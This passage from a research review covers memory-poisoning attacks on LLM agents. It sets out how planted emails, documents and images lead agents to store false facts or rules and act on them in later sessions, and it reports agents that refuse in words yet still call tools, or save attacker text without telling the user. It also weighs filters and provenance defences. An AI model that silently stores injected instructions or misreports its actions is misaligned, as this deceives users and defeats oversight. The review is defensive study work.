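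| Success from start to finish | 34.6% | 28.4% |

The percentages come from Xie and colleagues. The counts are inferred from those percentages and how much they varied, which fit 27 attempts in each of the three repetitions. The calculation is 37.0% × 93.3% × 100% ≈ 34.6% for GLM and 96.3% × 74.4% × 39.6% ≈ 28.4% for Llama.

By the end of the second session, GLM had followed the attacker 28 times and Llama 23 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking only the storage after the first session would have made Llama look far more vulnerable.

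GLM usually didn't store the planted content, but acted on it every time it was retrieved. Llama-3.1-8B stored almost all of it but often didn't act on it. Llama is a small, older model, so this may reflect a weaker ability to use what it had stored rather than caution.

In 55 of Llama's 81 attempts, planted content was still in storage at the end but had no effect in the second session, compared with two attempts for GLM. A more capable model that took over later might act on that content. Gadgil and colleagues raised a similar risk about switching models.

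### Results by storage type and attacker goal

The attack success rate averaged 41.9% across all models and domains. The domain averages were similar, at 45.0% for shopping, 40.4% for travel and 40.0% for finance. The models differed much more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate in every domain, from 53.1% to 73.6%, and Llama had the lowest, from 7.5% to 28.4%.

The write rate averaged 77.4%, the incorporation rate 86.3% and the activation rate 64.6%. Their product is about 43%, slightly more than 41.9%, because the product of averages generally differs from the average of the products.

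About 35 of every 100 attempts (77.4% minus 41.9%) left planted content in storage that had no effect in the second session. Each attempt had only one later session, with one request, so some of that content might have had an effect with a different request or in a further session.

Incorporation depended heavily on the type of storage. The planted content always entered the second session when the agent loaded the store automatically, but only about half the time when the agent had to search for it. In 79.4% of the cases where the content did not enter, the agent never ran a search.

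Xie and colleagues compare storage types only on incorporation, so their results don't show that automatic loading doubles the danger. The other two rates might also differ between storage types. For example, an agent might be more reluctant to save a stranger's text in a file that it reads at the start of every session.

The attacker's goal made an even larger difference:

| Attacker's goal | Success from start to finish |
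|---|---|
| Make the agent believe a false fact | 73.6% |
| Change an action the agent takes | 35.5% |
| Bias a choice the agent makes | 6.8% |

An agent easily accepts a false fact because it often has nothing to check the fact against. If its memory has the wrong deadline for returning a pair of shoes, it will probably repeat that deadline. Planted content meant to bias a choice has to compete with the criteria the agent already has. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight has already said how to choose, so a stored preference for one airline shouldn't matter much. In 52.7% of activation failures, the agent kept to its existing criteria.

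In *Hidden in Memory*, models often acted on false memories in related conversations, which may seem inconsistent with the 6.8%. The difference may arise because many of those memories were about personal tastes, which are relevant when a user asks for a recommendation. False preferences are probably more dangerous when the user asks an open question.

One possible exception in XSPI-Bench was DeepSeek, which made the biased choice in 41.2% of the finance cases. This rate varied so much between repetitions that it is hard to interpret.

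### Refusals that kept content out of storage

The agents failed to write the planted content to storage in about 23 of every 100 attempts. Explicit refusals accounted for 71.3% of these failures, or roughly 16 of every 100 attempts. In those cases, the refusal stopped the request and protected later sessions.

This is the best evidence so far that refusals can keep injected text out of an agent's memory. In the Claude Code trials, the planted text was already in the file when Opus refused to follow it. In XSPI-Bench, the agent has to save the text itself, so it can decline the request and save nothing in a single decision.

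An agent could write "I can't help with that" and still call the tool that saves the text. Xie and colleagues don't report how often agents did this. The 71.3% covers only attempts in which nothing reached storage, and an attempt in which the agent refused but still saved the content would count as a successful write.

Suppose that in $x$ of every 100 attempts the agent refused in words but saved the content anyway. The share of all refusals that left planted content in storage would then be:

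$\frac{x}{x + 16}$

| Refused but saved anyway, per 100 attempts | All refusals, per 100 attempts | Share of refusals that left content in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 16 | 32 | 50% |

The published results are consistent with all three rows. A developer could treat a refusal as a sign that the agent's memory is clean if the first row is right, but would be wrong half the time if the last row is right. In that case, the developer might never check, because the attack would appear to have failed.

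The missing number matters more here than any other result in the experiment, because it counts the attempts in which a refused interaction could change the agent later. Those attempts would also show whether an agent follows in its second session an instruction that it refused in its first. It should be possible to find the number by comparing the transcripts of the first sessions with the record of what each agent saved.

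### Refusing in words while calling a tool

Other experiments have found that models sometimes refuse a request and carry it out anyway, although the tools in those experiments didn't write to memory. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models improper requests in settings such as drug trials, finance and law. They counted cases in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message.

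This happened with every model, including in 219 cases where the instructions told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. The share of refusals in which it happened ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with those safety instructions to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 with instructions that encouraged it to use tools. How reliably a refusal indicates that nothing happened therefore depends heavily on the developer's choice of model and instructions.

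Cartagena and Teixeira judged the first message after the model had finished calling tools. Some models may have read a patient's record before declining to pass it on. Refusing at that point still limits the harm from a tool that reads data, but a tool that saves memories would already have stored the note.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested seven small open models with a tool that fetches web pages. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also refused the request in the same turn 33.6% of the time. The rate was zero for one model and 46.6% for another.

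If that 33.6% also applied to the writes in XSPI-Bench, about 26 of every 100 attempts would include both a refusal and a write, and 62% of refusals would leave planted content in storage. This calculation shows only that the published results don't rule out rates this high. The real rates could easily be much lower, because a model might be more careful about saving an attacker's text than about fetching a page, which changes nothing.

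Training a model to refuse may also make it act more safely. Nawal and colleagues trained the same models on written refusals, without any examples of tool use. In three models, this cut harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points, and they still used the tool for nearly all ordinary requests. The other four became less willing to use the tool for ordinary requests or stopped using it properly. Each model had only one training run.

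A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to what it will do once it has a tool for saving memories. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that five models had refused in chat and gave the models matching versions with tools available. The models made an unsafe tool call for 10% to 52% of these versions. The chat and tool requests were run separately and worded differently, so the results don't show a model refusing and acting in the same response.

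### When the agent doesn't decide what to save

Refusing can keep text out of memory only if the agent has some control over what gets stored. In *MemoryDojo*, separate software updates the memory after every session. This software receives the user's request, the agent's messages and everything the agent's tools returned, including any planted text.

Four of the five memory systems stored at least part of the planted text in about 98% to 99% of runs, although the agent had carried out the attack during that session in only 23% to 25% of runs. The fifth system, Mem0, extracts individual facts instead of keeping more of the session, and stored the text in 61% of runs.

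*MemoryDojo* doesn't count refusals, so some of these agents may have refused the planted instruction and others may have ignored it. Either way, the memory software received the text. A refusal might still help if the software detected it and left the text out, but the basic design doesn't require that.

The results also show that an agent can ignore an instruction at first and follow it later. With a memory system called A-MEM, the agent carried out the attack in the first session in 25.3% of runs, and in at least one later session in 45.7%. So in at least 20% of runs, the agent didn't carry out the attack in the first session but did so after the text had entered its memory.

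The agent had several more chances to carry out the attack in the later sessions, so this doesn't mean it trusted the text more once the text was in memory.

The protective refusals in XSPI-Bench are therefore most relevant to agents that choose what to save. They are weaker evidence about products where a separate program writes the memories, as in the example of the employee who moved to Lisbon.

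### Four filters

Xie and colleagues also tested whether four open guardrails could detect the attacks. They tested each one when the attacker's text first arrived and again when the stored content came back in the second session.

| Guardrail | Main purpose | Detected in first session | Detected in second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Check conversations for unsafe content | 3.7% | 0.4% |
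| Prompt Guard 86M | Detect prompt injections and jailbreaks | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | Detect explicit prompt injections and jailbreaks | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| PIGuard | Detect prompt injections with fewer false alarms | 14.8% | 36.2% |

Llama Guard's low scores are not very surprising, since it looks for unsafe content and a false note about a hotel booking may contain none. PIGuard is a fairer test because it is designed to detect prompt injection. It still missed about 85% of the attacks when they arrived and 64% when they came back from memory.

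The two columns cover different sets of attacks. The second-session test included only content that the agent had saved and that then entered its context, so PIGuard's higher rate there doesn't necessarily mean the same text became easier to detect. The first-session rates are all multiples of 1/27, so they may come from a fairly small number of different texts.

Part of the problem may be that these filters look for text that reads like an attack. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) describes the first Prompt Guard as able to detect both openly malicious prompts and data containing hidden instructions. According to Mozilla.ai's guide *Prompt Guard 2*, the second version dropped the separate category for injections and concentrates on explicit attacks. A wrong deadline for returning shoes contains no explicit attack, and a filter can't detect the error without access to the shop's policy. Planting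 false facts was also the attacker's most successful goal, but the published detection rates combine all three goals, so they don't show whether the filters missed false facts more often than the other two.

These results don't show how well leading commercial systems would do. Both versions of Prompt Guard have only 86 million parameters, far fewer than most current language models. A company could use a much larger model as its filter, and could also let it check where text came from or what the agent was about to save.

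A larger filter can catch more attacks, but it may also block a lot of ordinary work. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any message that might carry a risk, and tested it on their own attack. For an agent working with one set of hospital records, it flagged 123 of 135 attack messages but also 34 of 50 harmless ones, probably too many for the filter to be practical in a hospital. For a shopping agent, it flagged none of the harmless messages but caught only 53 of 135 attacks.

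The timing of the block also matters, because a block in the first session can stop the agent before it saves anything, while one in the second session leaves the stored text in place. That text could cause more blocks, as an old message can in a conversation with Claude, so a useful filter would need to show the user which stored item to delete.

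## Memory changes the user does not see: MemGhost and MemHarmBench

A user can delete a false memory only after noticing that something is wrong. The user could notice when the agent writes the memory or later, when the agent uses it. Two studies from 2026 measured how much an agent's visible output reveals. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focused on the writing of memories, and *MemHarmBench* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) focused on their use.

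### An email that changes the agent's notes

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can handle a user's email, calendar and files. It keeps its memory in text files, much as Claude Code does. It works in two modes. In the foreground, the user asks for something and reads the reply. In the background, a timer starts the agent on a recurring task, such as checking the inbox for urgent messages, and it normally messages the user only if something needs attention.

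Zhang and colleagues built WhisperBench, an email benchmark of 108 cases. In each case, the agent reads an inbox of ordinary messages and one message from an attacker, who wants the agent to save a false fact or preference. In a later session, with the email gone, a user asks a question that the false memory should affect. The cases involve health and safety, money, the accuracy of information, cybersecurity and disruption to the user's work.

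Zhang and colleagues ran an attack called MemGhost on this benchmark. The attacker can send only one email and never sees how the agent responds. The researchers developed the attack on 52 of the cases and tested it on the other 56. They counted a full success only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible output didn't reveal this, and the memory later changed an answer in the way the attacker wanted. The table shows the results for three of the six models, as percentages of the 56 cases.

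| Model and mode | Saved the false memory | Output revealed nothing | Changed a later answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background | 96.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.4, foreground | 94.6 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, background | 73.2 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, foreground | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, background | 94.6 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 78.6 |
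| MiniMax-M2.5, foreground | 98.2 | 21.4 | 85.7 | 21.4 |

GPT-5.4 and MiniMax ran in OpenClaw, and Claude ran in an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's development kit. With GPT-5.4 in the background, OpenClaw saved the false memory in 54 of 56 cases, and its messages gave the user no sign of any of those 54 saves.

MiniMax also saved the false memory in nearly every foreground case, but its replies usually revealed this because it tends to print its reasoning in them. Users generally regard this as a fault. Zhang and colleagues point out that hidden memory changes may become harder to notice as developers train agents to work without a running commentary.

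An output counted as revealing if it mentioned the attacker's email, repeated the false memory, warned the user or announced that the agent had saved something. This test assumes that the user doesn't watch the agent's tool calls or open its memory files. That seems fair for most people, though a programmer who had turned on a display of tool activity could have seen the agent write to memory.

For background work, the study's standard for a hidden memory change was stricter than OpenClaw's own. When a check finds nothing that needs attention, the agent ends it with a fixed phrase saying so, and OpenClaw discards any accompanying text of up to 300 characters. An agent could write "I saved a new payment preference" beside that phrase, and the user would never receive it. Zhang and colleagues would still have counted this as revealing the change.

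The attack also worked when Mem0, a searchable memory system that is harder for a user to inspect, replaced OpenClaw's text files. In that setup, the attack fully succeeded in 85.7% of background cases.

Zhang and colleagues' choice of cases probably raised some of these rates. They started with 200 candidates, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. Unsurprisingly, the same agent later acted on most of the memories it saved. The researchers also assumed that the attacker's email had already got past any spam filter.

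### Users hear about the attacks that fail

Zhang and colleagues also tried five simpler, much more openly worded attacks. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 never saved the false memory. Sonnet's output exposed the attempt every time, and GPT-5.4's did so in at least 75% of cases for each attack.

With MemGhost, Sonnet's output still revealed nearly all the attacks it resisted. The percentages for background work imply that Sonnet saved the false memory in 41 cases and revealed nothing in 41, with at least 40 cases in both groups. Its output therefore revealed the attack in at least 14 of the 15 cases where the attack failed to change its memory. By the same reasoning, it revealed at least 25 of the 27 failed attacks during foreground work.

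This makes the agent's warnings a misleading guide to how safe it is. An agent that warns its user about three suspicious emails in a month may be good at spotting them, but the user would have received the same three warnings if a fourth email had changed the agent's memory.

### Asking the agent what it did

A careful user could ask the agent to account for its work, so Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the foreground request that included the words "tell me what you checked and what actions you took". The table compares the results with those for the ordinary request, again as percentages of 56 cases. Hermes is another open-source personal agent.

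| Agent | Saved, ordinary request | Saved, asked to report | Full success, ordinary request | Full success, asked to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 75.0 | 1.8 |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 87.5 | 51.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 71.4 | 19.6 |
| Claude agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8 | 33.9 | 48.2 | 23.2 |

For GPT-5.4, one extra sentence nearly eliminated the hidden successes. On OpenClaw, they fell from 42 of the 56 cases to one.

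The sentence did much less to stop the agent from saving the false memory. OpenClaw still saved it in 38 cases, and in 27 the memory changed a later answer. Zhang and colleagues write that the rate of saving did not fall much, although a drop of nearly 27 percentage points on OpenClaw seems considerable. Having to report its actions may have made the model more careful. The user still had to read the report, recognise the problem and remove the memory.

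Sonnet 4.6 produced the most worrying result. In 13 cases, its reply revealed nothing unusual even when the user asked what it had done, yet in all 13 it had saved the false memory and later acted on it. Every inbox in this experiment contained an attack, which isn't true of ordinary use, where most such replies would be accurate.

The researchers tested the extra sentence only in the foreground. A user could add it to the standing instructions for background work, but OpenClaw might then discard a short report. A program could instead display its own notice whenever a memory changes, as Gemini does when it saves a fact about the user, so the user would not have to rely on the model's description of what it had done.

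### An audit tool and a hardened model

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentDoG, software that compares the user's request with the full record of an agent's actions, including those the user normally doesn't see. The record contained the memory write, but AgentDoG still missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on the Claude agent. A filter on the incoming emails did about as badly as AgentDoG did on OpenClaw.

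Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how well the memory write fitted the surrounding work. When an assistant reads an email about a changed appointment, many people want it to remember the new time. A record of the agent reading an email and saving a note can look entirely normal, so an auditor has to work out whether the note is true or whether the sender had any right to supply it.

Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, saved the false memory in 49.07% of cases, and its output revealed nothing in 98.15%. The paper gives no result for the same model without this training, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

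Most of these percentages fit a total of 107 or 108 cases, which suggests that the defence tests included the 52 cases used to develop the attack. That could make the defences look somewhat worse than they would on new cases. AgentDoG's false alarm rate is also missing, so even its better result on the Claude agent doesn't show that it is practical for everyday use.

A model may still not act on a false memory it has saved. In the cybersecurity cases, the agents saved false memories about as often as in other cases but acted on them less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training sometimes prevented the models from giving the harmful advice. Declining to follow the stored text would not by itself delete it, as with the private key in the Claude Code trials.

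### The right summary with the wrong recipient

By the time an agent uses a false memory, the user may have no reason to wonder where it came from. In an example from Wang and colleagues, expense report EXP-204 lists Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement. An imported note contains an instruction to name Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and the agent saves this as a rule. Someone then removes the note. When the user later asks for a routine summary, the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient but gets everything else right.

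A manager could check the report number and the amount and find nothing wrong. To notice the changed recipient, the manager would have to remember the right one or look at the original record.

*MemHarmBench* has 288 cases like this, made by combining 24 attack templates with 12 work settings, such as email, finance and software documentation. In 192 cases the planted rule is in outside material, and in the other 96 it comes as an instruction from a collaborator with little authority. The potential victims include the user, the workspace owner and outsiders, such as someone who receives an altered document.

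As outlined earlier, the agent reads the planted rule in an exposure session, and the researchers then check its memory and remove the source. They start the new session only if the agent has saved the rule, and the request in it doesn't mention the attacker's choice. They measure four things:

| Metric | What counts |
|---|---|
| Persistent memory injection rate | The agent's memory contains the complete rule after the exposure session |
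| Attack success rate | The finished work uses the attacker's choice |
| User task deviation rate | The work is missing, incomplete or breaks some other requirement |
| Agent trajectory anomaly rate | The agent loops, contradicts itself or shows another listed sign of trouble |

The task deviation rate deliberately excludes whether the detail the attacker targeted is correct, so the expense summary counts as complete even though it names the wrong company. Similarly, following a harmful rule smoothly doesn't count as an anomaly. The last two metrics measure whether anything else about the work might have made someone suspicious.

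### How to read the percentages

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times. The table covers the cases with rules in outside material. The last two columns divide the same number of successes by different totals.

| Agent and model | Exposures | Rule saved | Attacker's choice used | Share of saved rules | Share of exposures |
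|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 576 | 480 | 360 | 75.00% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini | 576 | 432 | 330 | 76.39% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 576 | 528 | 330 | 62.50% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini | 576 | 480 | 285 | 59.38% | 49.5% |

Wang and colleagues report the share of saved rules that agents acted on, so their range of 59.38% to 76.39% excludes every attempt in which the agent did not save the rule. Counting only saved rules also affects the comparison between agents. Claude Code with GPT-5 acted on a smaller share of its saved rules than OpenClaw with Gemini, but it had saved more, and both had 330 successes.

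The study's main figure combines three of the metrics. For each pairing of agent and model $c$, let $E_c$ be the number of runs in which the agent had saved the rule. Let $H_c$ be the number of those in which it used the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no anomaly. The average over the four pairings is:

$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{c=1}^{4}\frac{H_c}{E_c} = 55.71\%$

The attack success rate, averaged in the same way, is 68.3%, so in about four in five successful attacks the agent completed its work and showed no sign of trouble in its behaviour. A supervisor who looked only for unfinished work or strange behaviour would have missed most of the harmful decisions.

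Neither percentage is an estimate of how often attacks would compromise agents in ordinary use. The exposure task asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which gave the agent a strong reason to save the planted rule. If the rule wasn't in memory after the first attempt, the researchers could send one follow-up message. A user who only asks for a summary of a document gives the agent much less reason to save a rule from it.

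Separate tests without the follow-up had lower rates. In one, the agent ranked three options, and the planted rule told it to put a low-scoring option first. OpenClaw did so in 45% of 120 cases when that option was relevant to the user's request and 20% when it was less relevant. For Claude Code, the rates were 35% and 15%. These tests used different cases, so the missing follow-up may explain only part of the difference from the main results. A relevant option also probably looks less out of place to the user.

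The rules' effect faded slowly. When Claude Code had four unrelated sessions between the exposure and the ranking task, it chose the attacker's option slightly less often, down from 35% to 30% with GPT-5 and from 25% to 20% with Gemini. The user would then have even less reason to connect a strange ranking with a file from several sessions earlier.

The main experiment doesn't compare these runs with the same tasks after a harmless exposure, and some agents carried over more than their memory. A smaller test with images makes the cause clearer. Claude Code, running the newer Haiku 5.5, saw a seller's image on a web page and later ranked products in a new session with only its memory carried over. It put the seller's low-scoring product first in 2.5% of 240 cases after a clean image, and in 40.0% after an image containing a planted instruction.

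In that test, Wang and colleagues found no complete rule in memory in 114 of the cases with a planted instruction, but the agent still put the seller's product first in six of those cases. They suggest that their check may have missed some influence. Six cases are too few to be confident of this, since the agent occasionally made the same choice after a clean image.

### What a check on the output can catch

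How visible an attack was depended on the attacker's goal. When the planted rule changed how many attempts an operation could make, the judge found anomalies in 30.66% of runs, and in only 20.77% did the agent adopt the attacker's choice, complete the work and show no anomaly. When the rule changed a protected setting in a maintenance plan, the same was true of 83.42% of runs. Such a plan could include sensible validation and approval steps alongside the unauthorised setting, and those steps might make it look more trustworthy.

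A monitor that looks for strange behaviour would therefore do best against attacks that disrupt the agent's work. Even then, its alerts might be hard to interpret, because agents sometimes loop or leave tasks unfinished without any attack, and the main results don't include a rate of ordinary failures for comparison.

Checking the content of the work can catch more, if the check has the right information:

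| Altered detail | What the check would need |
|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring product comes first in a ranking | The scores |
| An expense summary names the wrong recipient | The approved expense record |
| An answer relies on a false preference | The user's own knowledge, or a record of where the preference came from |

The ranking is the easiest to check. The legitimate order in the image test followed scores of 92, 71 and 58, and the attacker's product had 58, so a simple program could find the mistake by sorting the scores. For the expense summary, a program could compare the recipient with the approved record. A filter without that record would miss the error, as with the false deadline for returning shoes. A false preference may not contradict any document.

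Neither study was designed to track what happened after an agent refused an attack. In the main part of *MemHarmBench*, the researchers started a new session only if the agent had saved the rule. Some agents may have declined the rule at first and saved it after the follow-up message, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Zhang and colleagues recorded many attempts that an agent exposed and didn't accept as true. But they counted a memory as false only if the agent had adopted the attacker's claim as knowledge, so a note about receiving a suspicious email wouldn't count, even if it quoted the email. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026) describes a test by the security company IronCore Labs in which OpenClaw's daily memory files kept parts of malicious messages that the agent had blocked.

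## Defences tested on stored attacks, and repair after one succeeds

A defence against a stored attack can act when the text arrives, when the agent saves it, when the agent reads it back, or just before the agent acts on it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) similarly groups published defences into checks before writing, on reading and before acting. In a May 2026 paper, since corrected, Leong tested six defences at different points against the same attack.

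### Six defences against one attack

Leong's agent could search a store of company documents, save facts to memory and send email. In the first session, a user asked it to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. The store contained a malicious document that looked like an internal policy and required the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. The next two sessions covered other work, and Leong wiped the conversation history after every session. In the fourth session, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update for the team. Leong counted the attack as successful if the agent emailed the attacker or sent the confidential project document to anyone unauthorised.

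Leong tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. He attacked each model 40 times with each defence and 40 times with none, and did as many runs without an attack, for a total of 5,040. Leong had picked models that readily stored the rule, and they stored it in every attack run, even with a defence in place. The defences could therefore differ only in what happened afterwards.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models |
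|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Minimiser | Trims the user's request to its relevant parts | 88.9% | 100% |
| Sanitiser | Looks for signs of an attack in the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval sanitiser | Looks for the same signs in retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Retrieval judge | Asks a small language model about each document | 88.9% | 100% |
| Prompt hardening | Adds security rules to the agent's instructions | 77.8% | 100% |
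| Memory Sandbox | Removes the tool that reads stored facts | 11.1% | 0% |

The percentages cover 360 runs per defence for all nine models and 280 for the seven in the last column, which leaves out two models whose results changed when Leong later repeated some of the tests. Almost every model did the same thing in all 40 runs of a condition, so the evidence is closer to nine observations per defence than to 360.

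The first two filters checked only the user's request. The malicious text was in a company document, so they never received it, and a better classifier in the same position would have missed it too.

The retrieval filters did receive the document, but neither stopped it once. One was a classifier built from 60 examples and the other a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters did no better in a later test. But when Leong showed the document to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged it in all 50 trials, with no false alarms on ten harmless documents. The small filters in XSPI-Bench may have had the same weakness as Leong's. Leong tested the larger models on only one malicious document, though, and not inside an agent, where they would make every document search slower and more expensive.

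Prompt hardening added four rules, one of which banned sending email to any address the user hadn't given in the current session. The seven models in the last column still sent the email to the attacker. Another rule required the agent to verify the source of a recalled fact, but the memory didn't record sources. In separate tests, GPT-5.1 followed a similar ban in all 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini violated it in all 50. A developer would have to test this defence on the exact model in use and retest it after an upgrade.

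### Why Memory Sandbox seemed to cost nothing

Memory Sandbox removes the tool that returns the contents of a stored fact. The agent can still save facts and list their names, so it can learn that it has an email policy but not what the policy requires. With this defence, eight of the nine models sent nothing to the attacker.

The defence had no measured effect on performance when there was no attack, because the agent still attempted its email in every run. But those runs had only one session, with no saved memories and a task that didn't need any, so an agent without a memory system would have got the same score. The defence would impair a task that depends on memory, such as sending a report to "the usual people". Leong acknowledges that the experiment didn't measure tasks that need recall. During the attack runs, one model, Qwen-2.5-72B, gave up when it found the tool missing and never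 attempted the email in its fourth session.

The sandbox also covers only one way for a model to reach the text. The malicious document was still in the company's document store, where some models read it again. In tests on Amazon Bedrock, the attack succeeded despite the sandbox in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 with gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 with GLM-5.

GPT-5.1 also went back to the document and sent the email in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong removed document search as well, the attack failed in all 285 runs. It also failed in all 210 runs where the recall tool was available but returned nothing, apparently because the model did not then look elsewhere. Leong collected these three sets of runs before fixing a fault in the memory tool, so the exact rates are uncertain. Because of the same fault, Leong had concluded in an earlier version of the paper that the sandbox made attacks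 more successful, but the corrected results do not support that.

With no defence, QwQ-32B drafted the email to the attacker but declined to send it in all 40 runs. With the sandbox on, it read the rule in the document store and sent the email in all 40. Leong could not reproduce this result later and treats it only as an illustration. It still suggests checking, before installing a defence like this, whether the model was already refusing and whether it still refuses when the same instruction comes from somewhere else.

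### Checking a memory before saving it

Memory Sandbox blocks every stored fact, while more selective controls are designed to keep the useful ones. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) evaluated several of these selective controls in a simulated office and measured their drawbacks when there was no attack.

Each run had 60 sessions and covered details about twenty invented companies, such as where to pay an invoice. The user stated some details directly, and others arrived in outside documents. Each run included thirty malicious items. Some contradicted what the user had said, some supplied a detail the user had never given, and some told the agent to send copies of material elsewhere. Motwani ran this five times for each of six models, for a total of 150 malicious items per model.

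The earliest control is a check on whether to store a proposed memory. Motwani tried a keyword filter, but it made no difference with any model because the content that persisted was the agent's own notes. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) screened 360 false statements before they were stored and rejected none. A filter applied only to the statement has nothing to check it against, as with the false return deadline in XSPI-Bench.

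Examining each entry separately can also miss harmful ones. According to *MemPoison* (2026), some entries look plausible alone and cause harm only when the agent reads them together, and others do nothing until a particular situation arises.

The agent's own judgment about what to save can do better, but it can also leave out genuine information. Claude Haiku 5.5 stored only 6% of Motwani's planted items, but it also stored only three of eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents. GPT-6 Luna stored none of the eight. Even with no defence, 4% of ordinary requests to Haiku and 5% to Luna needed a detail that was missing from memory.

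A developer can also restrict the kinds of facts an agent may store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends this as the simplest first step. An assistant that books travel could save seat preferences but never payment details, so the user would have to supply those each time.

### Recording where a memory came from

If a filter can't tell whether a statement is true, the system can at least record who made it. The software has to do this itself when it saves the statement. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) explains that the text alone is not enough to identify the source, because when an agent rewrites a web page in its own words, the note looks like something the agent worked out for itself.

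Motwani's software labelled the user's statements as trusted. It labelled anything the agent saved after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted, whatever the wording, and attached the document's identifier. Untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. When the system merged several entries $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ into one entry $m$, the result took the lowest trust and the earliest expiry among them:

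$\text{trust}(m) = \min_i \text{trust}(p_i), \qquad \text{expiry}(m) = \min_i \text{expiry}(p_i)$

Motwani tested the labels in two ways. In the first, the model could see the labels but the software did not enforce them. In the second, the software also limited what untrusted entries could do. The figures are percentages of the 150 planted items.

| Model | Saved | Success, no defence | Success, labels only | Success, labels enforced |
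|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models. When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and a model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only an untrusted entry was available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on it, while Terra did so in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

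Under the merging rule, if the user states an account number and the system merges it with a note from an email, the user's own statement becomes untrusted and starts to expire. The agent then asks for the number again. With labels alone and no attacker, Gemini completed 70% of requests without involving the user, down from 100% with no defence. In 80 of its 155 exchanges with the user, it requested information the user had already given.

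Motwani largely avoided this loss by never merging trusted entries with untrusted ones. Other designs can lose far more task success. In an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, cited by Motwani, giving a merged memory the label of its least trusted source cut task success to about 5%.

### Checking again on retrieval

A system can also leave memory unchanged and control which entries reach the model. It searches for entries relevant to the request, filters or reorders the results, and passes on what remains. This gives the system a second chance to stop an entry that looked harmless when the agent saved it, using information that has arrived since then.

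Ranking trusted entries higher, a seemingly milder version of this control, had severe effects in *Utility Under Attack*. Untrusted entries ranked below any moderately similar trusted entry, so none of the memories needed for 120 questions reached the model, and its accuracy fell to about 4%. The paper suggests reserving some places for untrusted entries instead of lowering their scores, but does not implement this.

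Filtering by source can also interfere with legitimate actions. Motwani cites a test by Cerruti and colleagues in which it cut unauthorised actions but reduced legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

Some systems compare retrieved memories with one another and discard any that don't fit the rest. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one such method relies on comparing lines of reasoning, which plain facts don't have. A stored shoe size, for example, is just a number, and there may be no second record to compare it with.

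Leong also tried editing the recalled text. A program removed any email address that wasn't in the user's current message, along with instructions about where to send mail, and gave the model the rest. Attack success fell from 100% to zero for three models, with 40 runs of each, even though the rule remained in memory. Editing keeps more of the memory usable than Memory Sandbox does, but it would also remove an accountant's address that the user saved last month. And it applies only to recalled memories, so it offers no protection when a model finds the same instruction in a document.

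### Limiting what a memory can authorise

Motwani's enforced version lets the agent read untrusted entries but stops it from acting on them alone. When a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the steps are:

1. The model names the stored entry it wants to use, or decides to ask the user.
2. The software checks that entry's label.
3. If the entry is trusted, the payment goes ahead.
4. If it is untrusted, the software shows the user the account number and its source.
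5. If the user approves, the payment goes ahead and the number becomes a trusted statement from the user.

The software lets the agent use untrusted entries for work with no outside effect, such as drafting a payment sheet. An untrusted entry can never trigger an action by itself.

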